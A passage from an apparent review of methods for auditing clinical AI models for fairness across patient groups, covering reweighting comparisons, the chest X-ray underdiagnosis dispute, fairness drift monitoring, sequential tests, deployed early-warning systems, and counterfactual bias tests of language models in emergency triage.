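- **Label shift.** The gap disappears between patients with the same outcome, provided that the model does not use group membership. PPV still differs, because the disease is more common in one group. A model that knew the group would score that group higher, and sensitivity and specificity would differ as well.
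- **Outcome or presentation shift.** Neither comparison is enough. A model that ignores group membership will generally give the wrong risks to at least one group, as the UK Biobank diabetes model did without ethnicity. If the model uses group membership and gets every risk right, the remaining gap comes entirely from the spread of risk.

Selection into the dataset is harder to deal with because the audit data may contain no sign of it. In one of the simulations, people without the outcome entered the dataset 80% of the time, while people with it entered 50% of the time in one group and 25% in the other. Among patients whose true risk is 20%, the rate in the dataset would be 13.5% in the first group and 7.2% in the second. A model that fitted these data perfectly would underestimate risk in both groups, more severely in the second, but would appear perfectly calibrated in an audit on the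 same data. If selection depends only on the recorded facts or on the group, a model that uses both still gives the right risks.

### The weighted comparison

To test whether a particular difference between groups accounts for a gap, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole patient population until it resembles the group in that one respect:

1. Choose a control variable V, such as age, that might explain the gap.
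2. For each patient i, estimate the probability of belonging to group a given V. This is the patient's weight, wᵢ.
3. Score the model on each patient. In the simplest case, mᵢ is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong.
4. Calculate the weighted average for the whole population, M, and subtract it from the group's own average:

M = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = P(group a | Vᵢ)

T = group a's average − M

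5. Calculate a confidence interval for T with the bootstrap. If V fully explains the gap, T should be close to zero.

Suppose an audit of a model that detects lung cancer on scans covers 400 patients with the disease. The model does worse on images from old scanners, which group B's hospital uses more often.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner: flagged, of all cases | 45 of 90 | 35 of 70 | 80 of 160 |
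| New scanner: flagged, of all cases | 189 of 210 | 27 of 30 | 216 of 240 |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 62% | 74% |

The weight for group B is 70/160, or 0.4375, for a patient scanned on an old machine and 30/240, or 0.125, for one scanned on a new machine. The weighted sensitivity is (0.4375 × 80 + 0.125 × 216) / (0.4375 × 160 + 0.125 × 240), or 62%. Group B's own sensitivity is also 62%, so T is zero and the scanners account for the whole gap.

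If the model had caught only 21 of group B's 70 old-scanner cases, group B's sensitivity would be 48%, the weighted figure 55.9%, and T −7.9 points. T would understate the gap between the groups because the comparison population includes group B's own patients. Group A would have a sensitivity of 62% with group B's mix of scanners, 14 points higher than group B's.

The weights here are probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1. Other weighting schemes divide by the probability of group membership, which can give a few unusual patients enough weight to dominate the result.

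Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method can fail to flag a poorly fitted model. In the example, T would be zero even if the developer had trained the model almost entirely on images from new scanners and a better model could catch 85% of cancers on the old ones. Controlling for the model's own score has a similar weakness. That version tests whether patients with the same score have the same risk in both groups, so a useless model that gave every patient a risk of 10% would pass if 10% of each group had the outcome.

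The method also fails if the control variable reveals the group. Models can recognise race from an X-ray, so an auditor who used the whole image as V would give weights near 1 to patients in the group and near 0 to everyone else. M would then be close to the group's own average, and T would be close to zero however badly the model performed. For images, a few named variables such as age and scanner type make better controls.

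The simulations trained each model on 50,000 artificial patients and tested it on 20,000 more. The results generally matched the theory. Controlling for the recorded facts removed the performance gap between groups under covariate shift, or when those facts revealed the group, but not in the other settings. Adding the patient's group to the model's inputs generally improved its predictions under the other shifts. Sensitivity or specificity often rose as the other fell, but net benefit improved.

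Pfohl and colleagues also tried the method on census survey data from California, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. When the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, the recorded facts explained much of the difference in performance, and adding race and ethnicity helped only slightly. Adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of enrolment in public health insurance for nearly every group, and the recorded facts generally did not explain the gaps in that task.

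The income model was also miscalibrated for people in the "Other" category. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not correct this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group was too small to influence the shared model. An auditor can run the same check. If a separately trained model does better for a group, the original gap was at least partly a failure of the shared model.

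### The dispute over chest X-rays

Causes are rarely this easy to separate in real data. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three US collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in all. They focused on the label "no finding", which means the image shows no disease. Their underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients to whom the model gives this label.

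In the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. In a collection from a government research hospital, however, the rate was highest for men and patients over 80.

Groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random errors would raise both rates, so the models must be selectively classifying patients in these groups as healthy. Their reasoning about random errors is sound, but it doesn't identify the cause. A threshold for flagging disease that is too high for one group would produce the same pattern.

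Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, expect a single threshold to give unequal error rates when groups differ as much as those in CheXpert, Stanford's chest X-ray collection. In CheXpert, "no finding" applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, and 14% to 21% of younger women. Developers can correct for differences in age and disease rates by resampling, reweighting or adjusting thresholds. But if clinicians have systematically missed disease in one group, someone has to relabel the images. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) made a related argument in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

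Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues considered setting a separate threshold for each group but saw serious flaws in this approach. Thresholds for small groups are unreliable, and the number of thresholds multiplies with each added attribute. Equalising both false positive and false negative rates can also require deliberately making predictions worse for one group.

The second objection concerns the labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports. The training and test images came from the same collections, so their labels shared any bias. Labels that repeat clinicians' missed diagnoses can hide a real gap, as in the earlier example of unequal diagnosis, or create a false one. This possibility is a good reason to distrust the test, but it does not explain the gap that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. Such labels would make a fair model appear to raise too many false alarms in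 the underdiagnosed group, and the published gap is in the opposite direction.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, the critics (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) tested their first objection on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They set the threshold so that 20% of all ill patients were wrongly labelled "no finding", then drew new test sets in which the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease rates.

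| Measure | White, original | Black, original | White, matched | Black, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients labelled "no finding", CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Ill patients labelled "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Sensitivity for pleural effusion, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Sensitivity for pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

Matching removed nearly all of the racial gap in "no finding", which is strong evidence that patient mix caused most of it. Matching did not reduce the gap for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In MIMIC-CXR, the model had lower sensitivity for Black patients but also fewer false alarms and a similar AUROC, which suggests that the threshold caused the gap. In CheXpert, AUROC after matching was also slightly lower for Black patients (0.85 against 0.87), so the model seems to have been somewhat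 worse at recognising the condition in them.

Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's images. The gaps hardly changed, which suggests that they came from the test patients rather than from what either model had learned. However, both collections come from US teaching hospitals and were labelled with similar software, so models trained on them could have learned the same bias, which weakens this evidence.

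In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022), Glocker, Jones and colleagues examined, for bias by sex and race, a chest X-ray model published by another company or laboratory. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) reports that the model performed unevenly across groups.

Later studies point to further causes:

- **Image settings.** *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that correcting for how staff took and processed the images reduces underdiagnosis bias. Part of the gap may therefore come from equipment and technique.
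- **Label noise.** *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists did not disagree disproportionately about any group in CheXpert, and concluded that label noise was probably not a major cause. This does not rule out shared bias, since radiologists who all overlook the same disease agree with one another.
- **Demographic shortcuts.** A model may use signs of age or race in the image as a substitute for signs of disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that models whose internal features revealed more about patients' demographics tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age and "no finding".

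The evidence that models use race as a shortcut is only suggestive. Glocker and colleagues could predict race about equally well from the features of a disease model and from those of a network trained on everyday photographs, so finding information about race in a model's features does not prove that the model uses it.

Yang and colleagues also tested models at new hospitals and compared each model's gap there with its gap at the original hospital, for 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute. In five combinations, models with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps at the new ones. One model trained on CheXpert had almost no difference between the sexes in how often it wrongly labelled ill patients "no finding". On MIMIC-CXR, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A model can therefore develop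 a gap at a new hospital even if the developer removed every gap in its performance on the original data.

The 2021 result is still cited without these qualifications. For example, *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* cites it as showing that X-ray classifiers consistently underdiagnose underserved patients. The higher error rates were real in those data. But showing that models also amplify clinicians' own underdiagnosis requires labels that do not depend on the original clinicians, and none of these studies had such labels for the full collections.

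### Comparing clinically similar patients

An auditor can also find pairs of similar patients from different groups and compare their scores. *Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI* (Xu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this called EquiLense, which they revised in April 2026. Its main measure is the mean predicted probability difference (MPPD). For each patient in the largest group, the software finds every patient with nearly the same clinical facts. It then averages the absolute difference in predicted risk across the matched pairs, separately for each group. A second version of the measure compares every group with every other.

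Xu and colleagues compared the scores of similar patients, using models they had built from the records of 59,047 surgical patients at Stanford. In a model that predicted delirium after surgery, White patients' scores differed by an average of 7.4 percentage points from those of similar White patients and by 11.9 points from those of similar Asian patients. The first figure reflects imperfect matching and ordinary differences between patients, so the gap between the groups is the additional 4.5 points. When the researchers removed race and ethnicity from the model, the differences shrank for most pairs of groups and accuracy barely changed.

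They interpret this as an improvement in fairness, but MPPD cannot establish that because it ignores whether the patients developed delirium. If Asian patients have a different risk of delirium from White patients with the same recorded facts, an accurate model should score them differently. Removing ethnicity would then lower MPPD and make the predictions worse. MPPD also uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show which group received higher scores. An auditor can address both problems by calculating the signed difference in scores for the matched pairs and comparing it with the difference in actual delirium rates between the two groups in those pairs.

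The result also depends on how similarity is defined. EquiLense uses cosine distance, which compares the pattern of a patient's values but not the size of those values. If age and comorbidity were the only variables, a patient one standard deviation above average on both would count as identical to a patient two standard deviations above average on both. Users can choose another distance, other variables and a stricter limit. A gap that persists across several reasonable choices deserves more attention.

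Xu and colleagues also report that MPPD was highest for Black defendants in the COMPAS data and for women in a dataset on income, as they expected from known biases. This shows that MPPD responds to large differences in scores, but it is weaker evidence that MPPD can detect unfairness, since researchers still dispute whether the COMPAS scores were unfair. Xu and colleagues describe MPPD as a screening measure that cannot separate bias from appropriate clinical distinctions.

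### When adjustment explains away an injustice

Every method in this section adjusts for something, and choosing what to adjust for is partly a moral decision. The argument for adjustment is that a raw performance gap can result from a difference in health rather than a fault in the model. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) argues that if a disease looks different in two groups for biological reasons, there is no guarantee that any model could detect it equally well in both. A hospital that insisted on equal performance might then reject a useful model, or reach equality by making it worse for one group. Adjustment can also help a hospital spend money on the right fix, such as new scanners instead of a new algorithm.

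The argument against adjustment is that patients experience the unadjusted error rate. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even where disease rates differ, because a group whose illness the model misses more often is disadvantaged whatever the statistical reason. The variables used for adjustment may themselves result from unequal treatment. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that comorbidity scores and body mass index can reflect unequal access to care. If one group has more advanced disease because its members waited longer for a diagnosis, matching on severity removes the effect of that wait from the audit.

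No statistical test can show whether a difference is unjust. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) points out that opposing causal explanations can fit the same data equally well, and that any measure of bias assumes a view about which causes are acceptable. Pfohl and colleagues assume that accurate prediction serves each group's interests, but say this should not be taken for granted.

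An auditor should report both the raw gap and the adjusted gap. In the lung cancer example, adjusting for scanner type reduces the gap to zero, but the model still misses 38 of every 100 cancers in group B and 22 in group A. Scanner type explains that difference but does not justify it if group B has older machines because its hospital has less money.

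## Repeated audits and effects on care

A performance gap measured and explained this year may be wider or narrower next year, because patients, medical practice, the coding of records and the model itself all change.

### Why an audit expires

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, looked for such changes in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicts death in hospital within two weeks. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP (used for heart failure) and D-dimer (used for blood clots). AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because the published error ranges come from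 retraining the model five times and do not cover chance variation between patients. The researchers detected no shift in the data when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test.

Coding rules can change who belongs to a group. *Opportunities to Enhance Coding of Homelessness in Canadian Hospital Administrative Data* (Richard, 2025) reports that hospitals identified more than twice as many cases of homelessness because Canada's national health information institute required them to code it in 2018. The codes still miss a quarter of cases, and two thirds of patients with a code were homeless in the past but are not now. A hospital that used these codes to compare its model's sensitivity for homeless patients before and after 2018 would be comparing two different sets of people.

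A hospital can also start using the same model on different patients. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year, clinicians had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. After the centre extended the model to a much broader population in February 2021, that number rose to 136, although it was 22 among the original kinds of patients.

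The O/E ratio of a second Vanderbilt model, which predicts readmission, seemed to decline in the last year of monitoring. The model may have begun to overestimate risk, or the hospital may have become better at preventing readmissions. If the ratio declined in only one group, an auditor would have to ask whether the model had begun to overestimate that group's risk or the group's care had improved.

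### Fairness drift in Veterans Affairs hospitals

Fairness drift is a change over time in the performance gap between groups. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tracked it across 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) facilities from 2013 to 2023. They trained three models on the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models' inputs were based on those of an American College of Surgeons risk calculator and did not include race. For each quarter from 2014 to 2023, the researchers compared performance between Black and White patients and between women and men. Clinicians never saw the scores, so the predictions could not have affected the outcomes.

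The study followed two versions of each model. One stayed as it was in 2013. Software monitored the other's calibration in the whole population, and when calibration worsened, a statistical procedure determined whether to leave the model alone or recalibrate it in one of three ways. Over the ten years, this process changed the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

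| Gap | Original model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients: specificity, pneumonia | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Black and White patients: accuracy, readmission | Stable, while performance fell in both groups | No effect on the gap |
| Women and men: specificity, readmission | Widened | Returned close to its original size |
| Women and men: specificity, mortality | Widened | Widened less |
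| Women and men: specificity, pneumonia | Widened | No effect on the gap |
| Women and men: calibration, pneumonia | Narrowed, because calibration worsened for men | Stable, and wider in later years than in the original model |

In the pneumonia model, specificity fell faster among Black patients, so false alarms grew faster among them. Women began with specificity 9 to 13 percentage points higher than men's in all three models, so the widening gap between the sexes means false alarms grew faster among men. Davis and colleagues report the same trends for accuracy, but this adds little. Only about 2% of patients developed pneumonia, so specificity makes up about 98% of the weight in that model's accuracy.

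Recalibration helped men more than women, who were a small minority of the patients, so the gap between them remained. The narrowing in the last row of the table was not an improvement.

Updating also lowered the readmission model's sensitivity below its 2013 level, which the calibration figures do not show. Without updating, the model became more sensitive over time. The likely reason is that readmissions fell from 9.3% to 7.3% of cases. The original model would then have overestimated risk and flagged more patients, while recalibration would have lowered the scores so that fewer patients reached the threshold. A hospital that recalibrates a model should therefore recheck the threshold and the sensitivity in each group.

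Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of comparisons, although they used a stricter significance level of 0.01. They also tested for straight-line trends, so they could have missed a gap that opened and closed within the ten years.

Even this dataset was too small for quarterly analysis of the smaller racial groups, so the comparison by race covers only Black and White patients. The counts below assume that each group had the average outcome rates:

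| Group | Surgical cases per quarter | Deaths | Pneumonias | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7,342 | 71 | 172 | 622 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 505 | 5 | 12 | 43 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 292 | 3 | 7 | 25 |

With five deaths in a quarter, one more or one fewer missed case changes sensitivity by 20 percentage points. These counts are totals for a national health system, and a single hospital would have far fewer deaths.

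### How long a window to use

A longer window contains more events but is slower to reveal a change. In the earlier example of a group with 45 events a year and a model with 80% sensitivity, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points for a full year and 23 for one quarter. If sensitivity in the group drops by 20 points on 1 October, the figure for the last quarter will reflect the whole drop, but its margin of error will be wider than the drop. The figure for the calendar year will be more precise but will fall by only 5 points.

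Subasri and colleagues had the same problem with COVID-19 in the Toronto study. They found no shift when they compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier years, but they detected one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used a rolling 14-day window. They could use such a short window because their method needs no outcome labels, only the distributions of a model's outputs for recent and earlier patients. A shift in the outputs is a good reason to bring the next audit forward, although it does not show that predictions have become worse for any group.

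### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure at regular intervals, with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. The simplest version, applied to a performance gap, raises an alarm when the gap is more than three standard errors from its expected value. It catches sudden, large changes. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at catching small changes that persist, because it adds them up:

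Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + gapₜ − expected gap − k)

Here k is an allowance for noise, often half a standard error, and the chart raises an alarm when S passes a limit such as five standard errors.

Suppose the expected gap is zero and each quarterly figure has a standard error of 6 points, which requires about 45 events a quarter in the smaller group. The allowance is then 3 points and the limit is 30. Gaps of 8, 5, 10 and 7 points in successive quarters would bring S to 5, 7, 14 and 18. None of these gaps would exceed the simple chart's limit of 18 points for any one quarter.

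If the true gap grows to 6 points and stays there, the CUSUM chart takes about ten quarters on average to raise an alarm, while the simple chart takes about 44, with a similar rate of false alarms. Even with the CUSUM chart, the model would continue to perform poorly for the group for about two and a half years. A hospital can detect the gap sooner by setting a lower limit for S if it is willing to investigate more false alarms.

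### Tests that allow repeated looks

An auditor who runs an ordinary significance test every quarter for ten years, each time on new patients and at the usual 5% level, has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that stays valid however often the auditor looks. To compare sensitivity between groups A and B, it works like this:

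1. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Before seeing the next result, the auditor chooses a bet λ between −0.5 and 0.5, based on earlier results. A positive bet means that the auditor expects the model to catch more cases in A.
3. The auditor takes one patient with the outcome from each group and records 1 if the model flagged the patient and 0 if it did not.
4. The stake becomes: old stake × [1 + λ × (result in A − result in B)].
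5. The auditor repeats this with new patients and declares a gap if the stake ever reaches 20.

If sensitivity is equal in the two groups, the expected stake stays at its starting value of 1, whatever the betting strategy. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, which matches the usual 5% significance level. If sensitivity differs, the stake tends to grow exponentially.

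Suppose true sensitivity is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. With the best constant bet, which is about 0.45, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 63 pairs of patients. If the smaller group has 45 events a year, that takes about 17 months. If sensitivity in B is 70%, reaching 20 takes about 225 pairs, or five years. An actual audit would take somewhat longer, since the auditor has to learn the best bet from the data. Comparing each patient in the smaller group with the average of several in the larger one would shorten the audit.

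Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test on each new batch produced far too many false alarms. Halving the significance level with every batch mostly controlled them but delayed detection, and the betting test was usually faster. Its guarantee also held when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through. None of the data were clinical, and the experiments did not involve outcomes that arrive months late.

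The basic version tests whether the groups are exactly equal, so it would eventually flag even a difference in sensitivity that arises when the model's risk estimates are correct. Chugg and colleagues also give a version that flags only gaps above a chosen tolerance, which a hospital could set slightly above the gap it has already examined and accepted. Either version can miss a gap that opens briefly and then closes.

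Hospitals that buy a model may see only its flags, not its scores. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops sequential tests for different levels of access. It treats score-based tests as useful substitutes, not as exact tests of a gap in the flags.

### Monitoring with few labels

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. They propose that hospitals first test whether the patient data have changed. If the data have changed, hospitals would then test whether performance has dropped by more than a margin set in advance, or below a fixed minimum.

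To check for local failures, the auditor can also record whether the prediction for each patient was right, then test whether the joint distribution of patient characteristics and correct predictions has changed since deployment. This can detect a model that has become worse for older women and better for younger men, even if its overall accuracy is the same.

Most of these tests need outcome labels. To reduce the labelling required, Dolin and colleagues suggest using substitutes such as billing codes, or having experts label only the most informative records, such as those where the model is least certain. They acknowledge that substitute labels can become less reliable over time. Their paper is a position paper without experiments. It lists identifying the affected groups and detecting gradual decline within them as open problems, although these are two of the things a subgroup audit most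 needs to do.

A group fails the proposed performance tests only if there is strong evidence that performance has declined, so a group with few labels will nearly always pass. An equivalence test would avoid this weakness, because a group would pass only if there were strong evidence that performance had not declined by more than a set margin.

### CHARTwatch and the care that followed

Such monitoring can show that predictions remain equally good, but patients benefit only if clinicians act on them. CHARTwatch is an early warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that identifies patients on general medical wards who are at high risk of dying or needing intensive care. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that unanticipated deaths fell by 26% after the hospital introduced the system.

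Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model*, asked whether patient groups benefited equally from the system. They compared admissions between late 2020 and mid-2022, when the system was in use, with admissions from an earlier period. They calculated which of the earlier patients would have triggered an alert, and weighted the two periods to make the patients comparable. The groups were based on age, sex, homelessness, neighbourhood material resources, and the neighbourhood share of racialised people and newcomers.

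Sensitivity was broadly similar across the groups. Specificity was lower in the oldest patients, so more of them set off false alarms. After deployment, staff recorded vital signs more often in every group, and antibiotic use rose. Prescriptions of glucocorticoids (anti-inflammatory steroids) rose only in some groups, including people from neighbourhoods with more resources and people from neighbourhoods with fewer racialised residents and newcomers.

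The largest change was in code status orders, which record whether a patient wants resuscitation if their heart stops. Among high-risk homeless patients, the share with a new order rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. The standard response to a CHARTwatch alert included a conversation about the goals of care. Homeless patients may previously have missed out on these conversations, in which case the rise would be an improvement. But the same rise could occur if clinicians were quicker to propose limits on treatment to homeless patients. To distinguish these explanations, an auditor would need to read a sample of the notes and see what the orders said and how the conversations went.

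Deaths in hospital among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall. No subgroup had a statistically significant change after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence that the benefit was equal across subgroups, because detecting a fall of that size with 80% power takes about 11,400 admissions in each period. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, reports that the main evaluation of CHARTwatch included 13,649 general medicine admissions in total, which is too few for any subgroup to have been large enough.

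Race, gender identity and language were missing or unreliable in the records, so the study cannot show whether CHARTwatch worked equally well for Black or Indigenous patients. The section on missing demographic data explains why the neighbourhood measures are a poor substitute. Physicians and researchers in the same hospital network have called for collecting self-reported race when people renew their health cards (Unity Health Toronto's *Collect data on race and Indigenous identity on health card renewals* (2023)).

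### CONCERN

CONCERN, an early warning system used in US hospitals, predicts deterioration from patterns in nurses' documentation, which can reflect their worry about a patient before vital signs change. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Lee et al., 2025) used data from a trial at four hospitals that had randomly assigned clusters of patients to CONCERN or usual care. Because of the random assignment, other changes in care are much less likely to explain the results than in the Toronto study.

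The rate at which clinicians opened the screen explaining a patient's CONCERN prediction did not differ significantly by the patient's sex, race, ethnicity or primary language. With CONCERN, the risk of death in hospital was 36% lower overall (hazard ratio 0.644, 95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778), and the effect was consistent across most groups. For patients whose primary language was not English, the risk was 58% lower (hazard ratio 0.419, 95% confidence interval 0.287 to 0.610).

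The published p-value for the language result is 0.0082. This is consistent with a test of the difference between the language groups, since the interval for non-English speakers alone implies a much smaller p-value. If the researchers made four such comparisons, for sex, race, ethnicity and language, the result would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction (p = 0.033). The finding is promising, but the study does not explain it. One possibility is that nurses' observations matter most for patients who have trouble describing their symptoms to a doctor.

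### When clinicians respond differently

Equal predictions can lead to unequal care. Among patients who would die without treatment, the share whom a warning system saves is:

Sensitivity × share of alerts that clinicians act on × share of deaths that the action prevents

Suppose a model catches 70% of these patients in both groups, and prompt treatment would save a quarter of those caught. If clinicians act on 80% of alerts in group A and 40% in group B, the system saves 14 of every 100 such patients in A and 7 in B. An audit of sensitivity would find no gap, and retraining the model would not help, because the difference comes from how clinicians respond to alerts. The hospital would do better to find out why staff dismiss more alerts in group B, and perhaps to set a standard response as St. Michael's did.

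Neither the CHARTwatch study in Toronto nor the CONCERN study could fully determine where such a problem arose. The CHARTwatch study had data on treatment but not on how clinicians engaged with the alerts, so it could not separate differences in prediction from differences in response. The CONCERN study counted screen openings, but a clinician can open a screen and do nothing, or act on a warning without opening the screen.

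Responding to alerts at the same rate in every patient group is not always the right goal. The oldest CHARTwatch patients had more false alarms, so they undergo more unnecessary checks and treatment if staff act on every alert. But if staff learn to take alerts less seriously in older people, those who are deteriorating may wait longer for help.

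## Auditing language models in clinics

Early warning systems such as CHARTwatch and CONCERN produce a score or an alert that an auditor can compare with what happened to the patient. Hospitals now also use language models, which produce text. Some of these tools, called ambient scribes, listen to a visit and write the clinical note, and others draft replies to patients' messages. Researchers are also testing models that advise on triage (how soon a clinician should see each patient).

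### Measuring text

An auditor can list the clinically important facts in a recording and count how many are correct, missing or distorted in the note, and how many facts in the note were invented. These counts replace sensitivity because a note has no threshold, and two good notes about the same visit may not share a sentence. *Beyond Time Saved*, a viewpoint published in October 2026, proposes checking a scribe in stages. The auditor measures the share of words the software transcribes wrongly, then how often it attributes speech to the right person, then how many clinical facts are missing from the note. Checking each stage helps locate the source of a gap between groups. If transcription is equally good for two groups but the notes omit more facts for one of them, the fault probably lies in the summarising.

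A language model can make different kinds of errors for different patient groups even when the error rates are similar, so an audit that compares only the rates can miss the difference. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* found high proportions of inappropriate answers whether or not the question mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity. The inaccurate answers tended to be illogical or to ignore health guidelines specific to LGBTQIA+ patients when the question mentioned an identity, and to cite clinical guidelines incorrectly when it didn't.

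The model can also change without the hospital knowing. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, warn that frequent, unannounced updates limit how well others can reproduce their August 2025 results. A hospital can keep a private, fixed set of test cases and rerun it at regular intervals and after every announced update. Each case needs several runs because a language model can give different answers to the same text.

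### Two ways to compare groups

A counterfactual test changes only the stated demographic detail in a fixed case:

1. The auditor fixes the clinical details of each case.
2. The auditor writes one version for each group, and one that mentions no group.
3. The model answers every version several times.
4. The auditor counts the pairs in which the decision differs, separately for each direction.

If the label has no effect, random variation should produce about as many differences in one direction as in the other. Evidence of an effect therefore comes from the imbalance between the two directions rather than the total number of differences.

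| | Counterfactual test | Subgroup audit |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | Versions of the same case | Different real patients |
| Requires | Permission to run test cases | Patients' recorded attributes and a way to judge each output |
| Can detect | An effect of the stated attribute | Any difference in quality, including one due to accent, dialect or an interpreter |
| Can miss | Cues that the test leaves unchanged, and errors common to every version | An effect of the label that leaves average quality the same |
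| Main difficulty | Test cases may not resemble real visits | Patients also differ in illness and in the care they receive |

Replacing "White" with "Black" in a patient's description does not change the patient's name, dialect, spelling or neighbourhood. A model could be unaffected by the word and still respond to those cues, which researchers have begun to vary. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) adds positive or negative wording about the same circumstance to a patient's description and measures the change in triage level. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) varies gender, writing style and format.

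These broader changes are harder to interpret because rewriting a message in another style may remove a symptom or make it sound milder, which could make a different decision reasonable. *The MedPerturb Dataset* also collects clinicians' decisions, so an auditor can see whether clinicians react to the same change. For a scribe, the equivalent test is to record one script in several accents.

### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

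Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a counterfactual test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, or about six per model for each version of a case. Because all the recommendations come from the same 1,000 cases, the results are less precise than they would be with 1.7 million independent recommendations.

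The models more often directed patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that LGBTQIA+ subgroups received recommendations for mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as other groups. The comparison with other groups deserves caution because it comes from a secondary account. If the baseline was instead the rate that doctors considered necessary, the ratio would measure excess referrals rather than a gap between groups. In either case, the ratio doesn't show how many patients are affected.

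Income had a different effect. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income patients. The models therefore did not consistently recommend more or less care for disadvantaged groups. The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

Results for one model or task may not carry over to another. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, including Qwen, and found that the type and size of the effects varied by model and task. Qwen suggested more transfers for uninsured patients but less need for pain medication in women. Developers have released much stronger models since Omar and colleagues' study, so a hospital needs to test the version it uses.

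### Teams of models

Some experimental systems have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, in the hope that their errors will average out. In their October preprint *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether racial differences also average out. They wrote short descriptions of 120 real emergency encounters and varied the stated race, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male".

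Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies first answered separately, then read one another's decisions in two rounds of discussion, and a final step combined their answers. In one arrangement, every copy read all the others. In the other three, the copies read only their two neighbours, read only the previous copy in a chain, or communicated through a central copy. Five models and four arrangements made 20 teams, and each team handled every case three times. The models were open-weight, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, and much less capable than the strongest models now available.

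All 20 teams triaged the Black version more urgently on average. The gap ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 levels on a five-level scale. Three of the teams show what this means in cases:

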